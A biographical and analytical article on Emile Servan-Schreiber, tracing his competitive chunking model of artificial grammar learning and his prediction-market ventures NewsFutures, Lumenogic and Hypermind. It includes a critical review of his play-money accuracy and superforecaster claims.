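# Emile Servan-Schreiber: from cognitive science to Hypermind

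## Carnegie Mellon and the theory of competitive chunking, to 1992

Emile Servan-Schreiber is a French cognitive scientist and entrepreneur. He earned his doctorate in psychology at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1991 with a theory of how people learn by grouping small things into larger familiar ones. Since 2000 he has run prediction markets, first through NewsFutures and then through its successor, Lumenogic. Lumenogic launched a market named Hypermind in 2014 and renamed itself Hypermind in 2019. His later writing is about collective intelligence, the ability of an organised group to solve problems or make judgements, often better than most of its members.

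In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays 100 if a certain party wins an election and nothing if it loses, and it trades at 70. A trader who puts the party's chances at 80% expects the contract to pay 80 on average, so she buys, which raises the price. A trader who puts the chances at 60% sells, which lowers it. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and one can read a price of 70 as the crowd's estimate of a 70% chance.

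Emile Servan-Schreiber is easy to confuse with two relatives. His grandfather, also Emile Servan-Schreiber, was a journalist who co-founded the French business newspaper *Les Échos*. His brother David worked at Carnegie Mellon in the same years and on related problems. David co-wrote Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), a report for the university's computer science department, and later papers with the same two colleagues on neural networks that learn sequences. The Servan-Schreiber papers on chunking from this period, written alone or with John R. Anderson, are Emile's. From here on, the surname alone refers to Emile.

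### What people learn from an artificial grammar

Servan-Schreiber started from a laboratory task in which people learn something they cannot explain. The experimenter draws a diagram of points and arrows, called an artificial grammar, and gives each arrow a letter, so that every route from entrance to exit spells a legal string. Boucher and Dienes (2003), in *Two Ways of Learning Associations*, describe the usual procedure. Subjects memorise strings such as MTVRX without being told that the strings follow rules. The experimenter then tells them that there are rules, without stating them, and asks which strings in a new set obey them. Half of the new strings do. People do somewhat better than the 50% that guessing would give (around 65% in one of the studies that Boucher and Dienes cite), but they cannot say what the rules are. Arthur Reber, the psychologist who reported the effect in 1967,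 concluded that they had learned the grammar itself without knowing it.

A simpler explanation is that people remember pieces of the strings they study. Perruchet, Vinter and colleagues (2002) give an example in *The Formation of Structurally Relevant Units in Artificial Grammar Learning*. Someone who studies SVDRT and HFVDX and splits them as SV-DRT and HFV-DX has the parts for two new legal strings, SVDX and HFVDRT. Someone who splits them as SVD-RT and HF-VDX cannot build either one, and can build HFRT, which is illegal. So people could judge new strings well without knowing any rules, provided they remember the right pieces.

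Servan-Schreiber and Anderson, a Carnegie Mellon psychologist, tested this in *Learning Artificial Grammars with Competitive Chunking*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology* in 1990. They put spaces between small groups of letters in the training strings, so that the groupings suited the structure of the grammar better for some subjects than for others. Subjects with better-suited groupings judged new strings more accurately. Subjects were also less sensitive to violations that preserved their chunks than to violations that broke them. This is hard to explain if subjects had unconsciously learned rules, since the position of the spaces should not affect someone who knows the rules.

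In *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Their subjects were extremely poor, though better than chance, at judging illegal strings made of legal letter pairs in the wrong positions. Subjects trained only on the letter pairs did about as well on an ordinary test as subjects who had seen whole strings.

Some of Servan-Schreiber and Anderson's subjects saw strings without spaces and did about as well as those who saw helpful spaces, which suggests that people can find good chunks on their own. Perruchet and colleagues thought this evidence indirect, because spaces may unpredictably change how people process a string. They therefore asked 78 students to mark with a slash where they would pause in reading 36 strings aloud, gave them ten minutes of work with the strings, and asked them to mark the strings again. The average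 number of different units fell from 38.5 to 35.5, so the students were reusing the same pieces more. There was also a small but real shift toward the grammar's own structure. The average unit length stayed at 2.8 letters, which fits less well with a theory in which practice combines chunks into ever larger ones, although ten minutes may be too short to see that growth.

### How the model works

Servan-Schreiber and Anderson turned the idea into a computer program they called competitive chunking. A chunk is a familiar unit in long-term memory, built from smaller units and recognised as a whole. *Classification of Dot Patterns with Competitive Chunking* (Servan-Schreiber, 1990) sets out the formulas.

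Every chunk has a strength, which depends on how often and how recently the program has used it:

strength = Σ T^(−d)

The sum runs over all past uses, T is the time since each use, and d, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the benefit fades. Anderson's theory of memory uses the same formula. If d = 0.5 and a chunk was used 1, 4 and 9 time units ago, those uses contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.33, so the strength is 1.83. If the chunk goes unused for 16 more units, its strength falls to 0.67. Strength never reaches zero, and the program never deletes a chunk.

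To perceive a string, the program looks for chunks in memory that match parts of it. A match is not enough for retrieval. It also needs support, which comes from the strength of the chunk's parts and not from that of the chunk itself:

probability of retrieval = (1 − e^(−c·support)) / (1 + e^(−c·support))

The parameter c sets how easily the program retrieves chunks. With c = 0.5, the probability of retrieving a match is about 0.43 when its support is 1.83, and about 0.17 when its support is 0.67. Published versions compute support differently. The dot-pattern paper adds the strengths of the parts, while Boucher and Dienes average them. For two parts of strength 1.83 each, again with c = 0.5, averaging gives a retrieval probability of 0.43 and adding gives 0.72.

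Retrieved chunks then compete. In the string MTVR, the chunks (MT) and (TV) both include the T, so only one can be used. In the grammar model, the strongest retrieved chunk replaces its letters and gains another unit of strength, while the losing chunks decay. The cycle then repeats on the shortened string. MTVR may become (MT)VR, then (MT)(VR), then ((MT)(VR)). A chunk's strength supports larger chunks as well as helping it compete, so practice on MT also helps every larger chunk that contains MT.

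When the program can retrieve nothing more, it counts the chunks that remain:

familiarity = e^(1 − nchunks)

A string reduced to one chunk has the maximum familiarity of 1. Two remaining chunks give 0.37, three give 0.14, and four separate letters give 0.05. To judge whether a string is grammatical, the program compares the number of chunks remaining with a running average over the last 20 strings. A string with fewer chunks than average is more likely to be judged grammatical.

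If at least two chunks remain at the end, the program proposes to join the pair with the greatest combined strength into a new chunk. The retrieval formula gives the probability that the program forms it. The new chunk starts with a strength of one.

This explains the experiment's result. If a subject has learned the chunks (MT) and (VR), a violation that swaps them still leaves two chunks, so the string feels fairly familiar, while one that splits them leaves four separate letters and feels less familiar. According to *Chunking as a Rational Solution to the Speed–Accuracy Trade-off* (2023), which reviews models of this kind, the program reproduced people's judgements of strings organised at two levels, like words within phrases. It also reproduced their tendency to divide the training strings into chunks when the experimenters had not done so.

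### Dots and letters

Servan-Schreiber next tried the model on pictures instead of letter strings. He used data from a 1984 experiment in which A. G. Knapp and James A. Anderson (a different Anderson from Servan-Schreiber's co-author) taught people to sort random dot patterns into three categories. Each category had a prototype of nine dots, and the training patterns were distortions of it. People saw a single distortion 24 times for one category, six distortions four times each for another, and 24 distortions once each for the last. The more distortions people had seen of a category, the worse they were at classifying its old patterns, but the better they were at classifying new ones and the prototype, which they had never seen. They always did better on prototypes than on other new patterns.

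Dots rarely fall in exactly the same place twice, so Servan-Schreiber added a rule that let a stored dot match a nearby dot in the picture, with a probability that falls exponentially with the distance between them. At the setting he used, a dot displaced by 25 units, the size of the distortions, matches a little under 30% of the time. The program kept a separate stock of chunks for each category and chose the category in which the pattern looked most familiar compared with earlier ones. Its results, averaged over 50 simulated subjects, reproduced all three of Knapp and Anderson's findings.

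The match was qualitative, with the curves rising and falling in the right order. Servan-Schreiber wrote that he had not tried many combinations of parameter values, because each run took so much computing. He therefore could not show how much the result depended on his settings. But he had not searched for settings that worked, either, since he kept c = 0.5 and d = 0.5 from the grammar study and took the dot-matching value from Knapp and Anderson's model. He did change the competition rule, so that compatible chunks now competed as teams and the team with the greatest total strength won.

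His dissertation, *The Competitive Chunking Theory: Models of Perception, Learning, and Memory*, followed in 1991. *Chunking Processes and Context Effects in Letter Perception* (Servan-Schreiber, 1992) took up an old finding about reading. An experimenter flashes a word such as WORK, covers it at once with a mask, and asks whether the last letter was K or D. Because WORD is also a word, the first three letters don't give away the answer. People identify the letter more accurately in a word than among unrelated letters. They also do somewhat better with pseudowords (pronounceable non-words such as MIPE) than with unrelated letters.

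The model began with eight kinds of line segment and built chunks from them, first for parts of letters, then for the 26 letters, then for parts of words and finally for 288 four-letter words. It ended with 51 letter chunks and 1,339 word chunks, so it had stored most items several times in different forms. The experimenter's mask added stray line segments to whatever the model had assembled so far. A letter standing alone could pick up a stray segment and turn into another letter, as P becomes R, but a letter already inside a larger chunk was partly protected from this.

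| Where the letter appeared | Correct choices by the model |
| --- | --- |
| Word | 84.4% |
| Pseudoword | 78.6% |
| Unrelated letters | 70.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. The model's scores fall in the same order as people's. The model also reproduced the odder finding that letters in words are identified more accurately than single letters when the mask comes early, but less accurately when it comes late. Single letters settle into a stable percept sooner, and the mask cannot disrupt a percept that has settled. This reversal is a better test of the model than the table, because simply rewarding familiar words would not produce it.

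The letter model chooses at random among compatible chunks, whereas the 1990 model used their strength. It then breaks some chunks up again, with a probability that falls as perception proceeds, to avoid settling on a poor first reading. The grammar, dot and letter simulations therefore support a family of related programs, but they do not show that a single mechanism with one set of rules can do all three tasks.

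### Rivals and later tests

Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Learning the Structure of Event Sequences*, counted the theory among the models that successfully account for key aspects of the grammar task. Ganis and Schendan (1992), in *Hebbian Learning of Artificial Grammars*, criticised it for leaving the neural mechanisms largely unexplained. The harder problem was that other models fitted the same data. Cleeremans and Dienes, in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Computational Cognitive Modeling*, point out that memorised fragments, letter statistics, whole strings or actual rules would all produce better-than-chance judgements, and that fitting some behaviour is a weak test for a model with free parameters.

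The main rival to competitive chunking was the simple recurrent network, which David Servan-Schreiber had studied with Cleeremans and McClelland. It reads a string one letter at a time, predicts each next letter using a copy of its previous internal state as context, and adjusts its connections after every error. It has no stored chunks. Boucher and Dienes looked for a case where the two models must make different predictions, and found one in letters that can be followed by more than one letter. If N follows D twice as often as V does, a network trained on prediction comes to predict N. In competitive chunking, DN and DV are separate chunks, and knowing one does not weaken the other.

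Boucher and Dienes trained people on strings with this imbalance. They then tested nine of them on strings that were all legal, scoring the test so that a preference for the more common pairs would give a result well below 50%. These nine averaged 51.4%. Another nine took an ordinary test and scored 58.9%, so they had learned something from the training. Boucher and Dienes then ran both models across a wide range of settings, 600 for the network and 150 for the chunker. On the imbalance test, the network scored between 29% and 52.5%, and the chunker between 45% and 53%. No single version of the network matched the human results on both tests.

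Their other experiment tested forgetting. The pair BV appeared only in the first half of training, and for some subjects BX appeared in the second half. After learning BX, the network nearly forgot BV, and its average rating for BV fell to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chunker's rating stayed at 0.97, and people again resembled the chunker.

This is the best evidence for the theory, because the results come from other researchers and could have contradicted it. The groups were small, though, and the program was a simplified version that could join only two units at a time. Boucher and Dienes also report that in earlier work by Dienes, the model learned far too much with c = 0.5, the value in both of Servan-Schreiber's 1990 simulations. It scored around 80%, while people scored about 65%.

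Competitive chunking also has two limits that changing its parameters cannot remove. It needs the whole string before it starts, so it does not extend naturally to tasks in which people react to one item at a time. Its knowledge also stays tied to particular letters. If three different openings lead to the same point in the grammar, a recurrent network can learn to treat them as equivalent, but the chunker must learn every continuation separately for each opening.

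Later models kept the idea of chunks but formed them in different ways. PARSER, which Pierre Perruchet and Annie Vinter published in 1998, can find the words in an unbroken stream of syllables. It cuts the stream into pieces of random size; pieces that recur gain weight and the others fade. In *TRACX*, French and colleagues (2011) instead used a neural network to extract chunks. They called PARSER the best-known model of its type, which might once have been true of competitive chunking.

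Competitive chunking still does well in some direct comparisons. *Statistical and Chunking Processes in Adults' Visual Sequence Learning* reports three experiments on whether adults watching sequences of images store whole units or only the odds that one item follows another, and competitive chunking fitted the results best. There is no consensus on how to explain the grammar task. *Comparing Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Network Architectures with Human Behavior* (2020) lists chunking as one of several explanations still in contention, along with rules, small fragments of rules and recurrent prediction. *Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (2025) objects that competitive chunking, PARSER and TRACX learn from the statistics of their input and take almost no account of what the learner has been told to do, although a person who must respond quickly may have reason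 to form different chunks from one who must respond accurately.

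## From artificial intelligence and journalism to NewsFutures, 1990s to 2009

After his doctorate, Servan-Schreiber worked as an artificial intelligence engineer at Ilog, which sold AI-based software to businesses. According to Vator's profile *Emile Servan-Schreiber*, from the NewsFutures years, he later co-wrote two science CD-ROMs, *The Challenge of the Universe* and *Secrets of the Mind*, which drew on the work of 18 scientists, including eight Nobel laureates. He also worked as a journalist at a science magazine. In the Agenda Pública interview *Can a citizen network predict the future of war* (2026), he recalls that AI was so out of fashion in the 1990s that "everybody thought we were clowns", and that he went into journalism to look for new ideas.

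He found one in an article by the economist Robin Hanson, according to a history published by his company, now called Hypermind. Hanson had argued since 1990 that scientists should bet on whether new theories would prove true. The odds would then show what informed people believed, regardless of which theories were in fashion.

In the interview, Servan-Schreiber gives two reasons why the idea appealed to him. As a cognitive scientist, he thought that all intelligence comes from interactions among many simpler parts, such as the neurons in a brain. The web had connected large numbers of human brains for the first time, so perhaps that network could be intelligent too. As a journalist from a family of newspaper and magazine founders, he thought that the press informed its readers but then did nothing with what they knew. In a prediction market, readers could use what they learned from the news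 to contribute forecasts of future news.

He gave this account 26 years later and may have remembered events as neater than they were. But he already held both views in the NewsFutures years. In ABC News' *Hedging Your Bets on Current Events* (2008), he called prediction markets the "future of journalism" and compared a market to a brain made of "individually stupid neurons". The comparison does not explain why a market's price should be accurate, since connected people can also copy each other's mistakes. Judging accuracy requires comparing a record of forecasts with the results.

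### How the game worked

Servan-Schreiber and Maurice Balick built the first version of NewsFutures in Annapolis, Maryland, in the spring of 2000. Midas Oracle's *Prediction Markets Timeline* dates the company's founding to March, while other accounts give May. The site opened in France in September 2000 and in the United States in April 2001, and the company later added a Hungarian version.

Federal rules on commodities trading and laws against internet gambling kept most American prediction markets from taking real bets, as the Sun Journal explained. NewsFutures was a play-money market, in which traders stake free virtual currency rather than their own money, though the best may win prizes.

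The NewsFutures currency was the X$. A winning contract paid X$100, and players traded with one another at prices between X$1 and X$100. NewsFutures also offered a contract for the opposite outcome, a feature that Midas Oracle credits it with introducing. On other exchanges, a trader who thought an event unlikely had to sell a contract she did not own, which confused beginners. On NewsFutures she could buy the opposite contract. If a contract on the Boston Celtics winning a title cost X$30, the contract on their not winning cost about X$70.

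New players received a small sum of play money, as did anyone whose holdings fell below a certain level. At the end of each month, the richest players could bid their play money in auctions for a few real prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) report in *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* that by late 2003 some players had accumulated as much as 20,000 times the initial sum. These players could move prices far more than a beginner could.

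From late 2001 to early 2004, *USA Today* ran the American sports market on its website under the name Sports Exchange and included its live probabilities in articles. In January 2002, for example, readers could see the odds on which team the baseball player Juan Gonzalez would join, before he chose Texas over the New York Mets. This was close to what Servan-Schreiber meant by forecasts as journalism, since the newspaper was publishing its readers' predictions as part of the news.

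Companies soon wanted forecasts of their own. The drug maker Eli Lilly sponsored ten public markets about its industry on NewsFutures in April 2003, and in February 2004 it began running internal markets on the company's software. By 2008, the customers included Pfizer, Frito-Lay, Renault, Arcelor and Siemens, according to ABC News. This business depended on play-money markets being accurate enough, because a company can hardly ask its employees to bet their own money on its sales forecasts.

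### The Pentagon's market and a bet over wine

James Surowiecki, a business columnist at *The New Yorker*, wrote in March 2003 that NewsFutures traders were trying to do the same job as columnists and television pundits, and that the markets were far more likely to be right. He also discussed the site in the opening pages of his bestseller *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004). But he warned in CBS News' *The Crowd Knows Best*, which also featured Servan-Schreiber, that crowds go wrong when people pay too much attention to those around them. This is a risk in a market, where everyone can see the price.

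Others thought the evidence did not justify the enthusiasm. In *Prediction Markets*, a post on his website, the statistician Edward Tufte (2003) called the validation of such markets "unsystematic, anecdotal" and doubted that the size of a bet showed how much the bettor knew. Servan-Schreiber replied there the following year, describing an experiment in which several hundred people predicted award nominees both by answering a poll and by trading. The poll was right 50% of the time and the market 75%. His reply does not give the number of predictions, so it is unclear how much of the gap was luck.

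Tufte wrote just after a political scandal over prediction markets. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had planned a Policy Analysis Market, in which people would bet on events in the Middle East. Science News gives Syria's economic output and Iran's political instability as examples. The developers also suggested on their website that users might propose markets on terrorist attacks and assassinations. On 28 July 2003, two senators demanded an end to the project, and the Pentagon quickly dropped it.

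Three days later, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz criticised the cancellation in *The Washington Post*. *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market* (2003), a letter to the same newspaper, answered that the project would have invited manipulation by people who wanted to win their bets.

Servan-Schreiber disputed the belief that a market needs real money to forecast well. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), he recalls challenging Wolfers, then at Stanford, on a *Washington Post* online forum to bet that real-money markets were more accurate than NewsFutures. Wolfers staked a bottle of Californian wine against a French one.

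Servan-Schreiber thought the scandal also helped the industry by making prediction markets widely known. Ken Kittlitz, a co-founder of the Foresight Exchange, an older play-money market, told Midas Oracle that Surowiecki's book had mattered more.

### The football experiment

To settle the bet, Servan-Schreiber and Wolfers worked with David Pennock, a computer scientist who studied prediction markets, and Brian Galebach, who ran online forecasting contests. They compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, a real-money exchange based in Ireland that served mainly American customers. Both offered equivalent contracts on which team would win each National Football League game.

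The experiment covered 208 games over 14 weeks, from 4 September to 8 December 2003. For each game, a program recorded the last trade on each site before noon Eastern time on game day. The traders did not know about the study. A typical game drew about 100 traders on NewsFutures, out of some 11,000 active members. TradeSports did not disclose its number of traders per game, but trading there averaged $7,530 per contract.

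The researchers also entered both sets of prices in Galebach's contest, ProbabilityFootball, against 1,947 individual contestants. Each contestant gave a probability for every game and scored

points = 100 − 400 × (probability given to the losing team)²

A contestant who gives a team a 90% chance gains 96 points if it wins and loses 224 if it loses. If she really believes the chance is 70%, her expected score from saying 90% is 0.7 × 96 − 0.3 × 224, which is zero. If she says 70%, she gains 64 points or loses 96, and her expected score is 16. No other answer has a higher expected score, so she does best by reporting the chance she believes.

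The two markets finished almost level:

| | Average of contestants' forecasts | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.443 | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| Average points per game | 9.32 | 12.41 | 12.43 |
| Contest rank after 14 weeks | 39th | 12th | 11th |

The mean absolute error is the average probability given to the losing team. At the end of the 21-week season, NewsFutures ranked 6th and TradeSports 8th. Wolfers settled his lost bet with a bottle of Stanford-label chardonnay.

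Both markets were also well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities closely matched the results. NewsFutures gave its favourites an average chance of 65.6%, and they won 66.8% of their games. On TradeSports the average was 65.1%, and the favourites won 135 of 208 games, or 64.9% (the article prints 65.9%).

A simple average of the contestants' forecasts, with no trading, ranked 39th in the contest, ahead of about 98% of the individuals. Most of the markets' lead over individuals could therefore have come from combining many opinions rather than from trading, and a poll can also combine opinions. The markets still beat this average by about three points a game.

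### Does a draw mean that money makes no difference?

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggested that two effects had cancelled each other out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to do research, but it also gives more influence to people with more to bet, who may have inherited their wealth or earned it through skills unrelated to forecasting. In a play-money market, players can become rich only by forecasting well, so people with good records have more influence on the price. The experiment did not measure either effect, and the researchers presented their explanation as speculation.

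They also cautioned that their result may reflect how much research on American football is already freely available. Newspapers and television cover the sport in great detail, and large betting markets already reward people for studying it, so the extra research that real money encourages may add little.

The lack of a significant difference also does not show that the two markets were equally accurate, because the test could have missed a small difference. The gap in mean absolute error was 0.003, and the article gives a standard error of 0.016, so either market could have been better by almost 0.03. NewsFutures beat the contestants' average by much less than that, only 0.007.

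But the published standard error seems too large. It matches the figure one gets by treating the two markets' errors as independent, although both markets forecast the same games and an upset increased both their errors. Their prices for a given game differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A rough calculation from these numbers gives a standard error of about 0.003. The true difference probably lay between a TradeSports lead of 0.003 and a NewsFutures lead of 0.009, so the two markets were close on football.

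NewsFutures's tiny lead on this measure means little, because absolute error rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes that a team has a 70% chance of winning has an expected error of 0.42 if she forecasts 70%, but only 0.30 if she forecasts a certain win. NewsFutures prices were slightly more extreme than those on TradeSports. The lead almost disappears under the contest's scoring rule, which does not reward exaggeration.

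Two further tests in the article are less helpful. The first measured how much a trader could have made in each market by following the other's prices. Using NewsFutures prices to trade on TradeSports would have returned 4.8%, and the reverse 8.0%, which slightly favours TradeSports. The second was a regression that predicted the winners from both prices and gave them nearly equal weights, 0.50 and 0.51. The researchers took this as a sign of equal accuracy, but the standard errors were 0.75 and 0.72, so the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that only one market's price mattered.

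NewsFutures might not have done as well without real-money betting elsewhere, because its traders could look up bookmakers' odds, or the prices on TradeSports itself, before they traded. The researchers argued that the markets had not simply copied public odds, since their prices differed. But traders could have started from the published odds and adjusted them a little. If many did, NewsFutures relied partly on the work of people who had money at stake. The experiment also could not isolate the effect of money, because people chose which site to join, and those who gamble may differ from those who play for fun.

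### Beyond sport

Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets*, extended the comparison to events outside sport and found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on those events. They used a method similar to a sequential test, which weighs the evidence as each result comes in and stops when the evidence is strong enough to decide.

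This is the most important qualification to the football result, and it fits the explanation offered by Servan-Schreiber and his co-authors. When less information is freely available, research matters more, and the money that rewards it may matter more too. This does not prove that money caused the difference, since real-money and play-money sites can also differ in their traders and in how much they trade. Servan-Schreiber's later comparison of the Hypermind market with two betting markets, on four political events, had the opposite result.

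In his 2026 article, he writes that the football experiment disproved the claim that prediction markets only work because traders have real money at stake. NewsFutures finished in the top 1% of the contest with none of its traders' money at risk, which is good evidence against such a strong claim. However, one season of football is not enough to support his further conclusion that money "did not matter at all".

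Critics continued to blame bad forecasts on low stakes. In early 2008, NewsFutures and many other markets put Barack Obama's chance of winning the New Hampshire primary above 80%, but Hillary Clinton won. Barry Ritholtz, who ran a financial research firm, argued that small stakes give people little reason to be accurate and may attract traders who are more passionate about politics and less objective. One miss is weak evidence for this, because even well-calibrated 80% forecasts should be wrong about one time in five.

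Servan-Schreiber answered that people who know nothing stay out, and people who wrongly think they know something are soon eliminated. On NewsFutures, "eliminated" could only mean losing their influence, because the site gave more play money to anyone who ran low. Even the site's most successful trader, a lawyer who played as azriel0, was unconvinced, telling ABC News that he would take "the reasoning, knowledgeable individual over the crowd any day".

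### Betting for charity

In 2007 NewsFutures launched Bet2Give, a real-money market whose winnings went to charity. Traders paid to open an account and then bought and sold shares with a payout of $1, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Web Site Encourages Gambling for Charity* (2008). The winners chose which charities received the money. Servan-Schreiber said he wanted to make interest in betting "a force for good rather than a quick profit".

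Marginal Revolution's *Non-profit prediction markets* (2008) added an economic argument for the design. Ordinary prediction markets are zero-sum, so traders cannot on average expect to come out ahead. If only well-informed people trade, there may be too few trades, and if too many people bet for fun, the prices mean little. Giving to charity offers people another reason to take part and might attract a better mix of traders.

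Bet2Give was too small to show whether this worked. By April 2008 it had 400 traders and had raised about $1,000.

Meanwhile, the corporate business was moving beyond forecasts. In 2008 NewsFutures created the Idea Pageant, a platform based on predictions, for InterContinental Hotels Group. Hundreds of the group's technology staff used it to propose ideas for new services and pick the best. NewsFutures closed its public game in October 2009. The game had run for nine years and offered contracts on more than 120,000 events.

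## Lumenogic and Hypermind, 2010 to the present

After closing its public game in 2009, NewsFutures moved further into consulting. Two strategy consultants, Ed Rhoads and Abe Medawar, joined in 2010, and the company renamed itself Lumenogic. It built online systems that large organisations used to collect forecasts and ideas from their employees, and its customers included the US Air Force. In 2014 Lumenogic launched a public play-money market called Hypermind, and in 2019 the company took that name.

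Hypermind sells two main products besides forecasts from its market. Prescience runs prediction polls, in which people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. Storm, which grew out of the Idea Pageant, lets employees propose and rank ideas. The French electricity company EDF has used the two products in more than 50 internal projects since 2021.

In *Mesures, démesures et modèles de l'intelligence collective*, a lecture he gave in November 2025, Servan-Schreiber said that when employees bet on sales, projects or regulation, their collective forecasts beat the company's usual methods 70% of the time and are on average 15% to 30% more accurate. He did not name the companies or say how many forecasts he had compared, so these figures are closer to a sales claim than to a finding, and they are harder to check than his public forecasting projects.

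### The Good Judgment Project and prediction polls

In 2012 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked Lumenogic to bring its knowledge of prediction markets to the Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania. The project was one of five teams in a four-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. About 10,000 volunteers answered hundreds of questions about world politics. Each year, the project labeled the most accurate 2% or so "superforecasters" and grouped them into teams.

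The project ran prediction markets and prediction polls side by side. In a poll, participants enter a probability, such as 70%, instead of trading, and can change it whenever they like. This is easier for people who have never traded. It also leaves a record of what each person believed on each day, which the organisers can use to decide whose opinion should count for more.

A typical formula gives more weight to people with good records, drops old forecasts, and averages the rest. It then pushes the average away from 50%, a step called extremizing. Suppose several people each reach 70%, but for different reasons. Anyone who knew all of their reasons would probably be more confident than 70%, and a plain average misses this. One common correction is

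adjusted p = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With a = 2, the correction turns 70% into 84%. The right value of a depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If they have all read the same article, the correction makes their combined forecast overconfident.

Servan-Schreiber co-authored the project's comparison of markets and polls, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2016). *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) cites it as showing that polls are as accurate as markets. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), which used three seasons of the project's data, found that the two are also equally good at identifying people who will do well in an elite poll. This was commercially useful to Hypermind, which could use its market to find skilled forecasters and then invite them to answer clients' questions in polls.

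### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

Servan-Schreiber often says that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%. In his 2025 lecture, he identified the professionals as CIA analysts. He told Agenda Pública that 10,000 amateurs as a group had matched the analysts, and that the best 2% had beaten them by about 30% while earning only $200 a year.

The figure goes back at least to a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. Later writers supported the figure with an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and colleagues. That study cannot be the whole source, because fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when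 the column appeared, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and say they do not know what Ignatius saw.

Goldstein's study covered 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. It compared a prediction market for intelligence analysts with the Good Judgment Project's most accurate method, a weighted and extremized poll. The study used the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. The poll scored about 0.15 and the market about 0.23. Using unrounded scores, the poll's was 34.7% lower.

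The research consultancy Arb examined what this shows in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The poll combined superforecasters with the project's ordinary volunteers, who greatly outnumbered them. Arb's post described the result as a win for superforecasters until a reader objected, and Good Judgment confirmed that the reader was right.

The two sides also used different methods. In their own prediction market, the amateurs did only about as well as the analysts did in theirs, and a plain average of the amateurs' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 34.7% may therefore come from the formula, and the analysts might have gained as much if anyone had applied it to their forecasts. Goldstein and his colleagues also chose the winning method after seeing the results, although several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

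The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their expertise. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, noted in the comments on Arb's post that analysts specialise, while the questions covered a wide range of subjects.

Some indirect evidence points the other way. The following year, the project ran a market for superforecasters only, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the winning poll method's. If that had also been true a year earlier, superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market by roughly a third. But nobody ran that comparison, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that Good Judgment has no data on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst.

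The evidence supports part of Servan-Schreiber's account. Amateurs matched analysts when both groups traded in markets, and the best formula for combining amateurs' forecasts beat the analysts' market by about a third. But the data don't show that the top 2% were 30% better than CIA professionals. He was more careful in a 2013 comment on INSEAD Knowledge's *Price wise forecasting*, saying only that a market of the top 2% can beat a market of less skilled people. Arb thanks him for comments on its post, so he probably knew of the objections when he repeated the stronger claim in 2025 and 2026.

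### The Hypermind market's record

The Hypermind market works much as NewsFutures did, but it divides $5,000 a year in cash among traders in proportion to their play-money profits. Servan-Schreiber reports nearly a million trades on more than 1,000 questions since 2014. He says events priced at 80% happened very close to 80% of the time and events priced at 25% happened 25% of the time, and he puts the overall match between prices and outcomes at 99.4%.

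The million trades provide evidence closer in size to 1,000 forecasts than to a million, because an average question attracted almost 1,000 trades and all the prices on one question share a single result. If a contract trades 500 times at around 80% and the event happens, that counts as one success. The record is still substantial, and good calibration over 12 years is hard to achieve by luck.

But good calibration does not make forecasts informative. Suppose that half of all the events on a list happen. Someone who gives every one of them 50% is perfectly calibrated and has told us nothing. Someone else gives half of the events 90% and the other half 10%, and is also right at those rates. She is no better calibrated, but her forecasts are far more useful. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two qualities in 1973:

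Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures the gap between stated probabilities and results, so zero is perfect. Resolution measures how far the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and is 0.25 for both people here. The first person has a resolution of zero and a Brier score of 0.25, while the second has a resolution of 0.16 and a score of 0.09. Servan-Schreiber's calibration figures concern only reliability. To judge how informative the market's forecasts were, one would also need their resolution, or a comparison of their Brier score with another forecaster's on the same questions.

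In 2016 and 2017, Servan-Schreiber compared Hypermind's daily prices with those of two real-money markets, PredictIt in the United States and Betfair in Britain, for the Brexit referendum, Donald Trump's nomination and election, and Emmanuel Macron's election. In his comparison, Hypermind was the smallest of the three markets and the most accurate on all four events. On average it did 16% better than PredictIt and 17% better than Betfair. The day before the French runoff, the bookmaker Ladbrokes tweeted that Hypermind's odds had been "the best guide throughout this."

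If the three markets had been equally good and the events unrelated, Hypermind would have had a 1 in 81 chance of coming first on all four. But the events were related, because Brexit and Trump's two victories were all upsets, and the market that gave the favourite the lowest probability scores best after an upset. If one market gives the favourite 80% and another gives it 73%, the second market's squared error is 17% lower if the favourite loses and 82% higher if it wins. A market that gave favourites slightly lower probabilities could have won this comparison without better information than its rivals, and would have lost a similar one in a period when favourites won.

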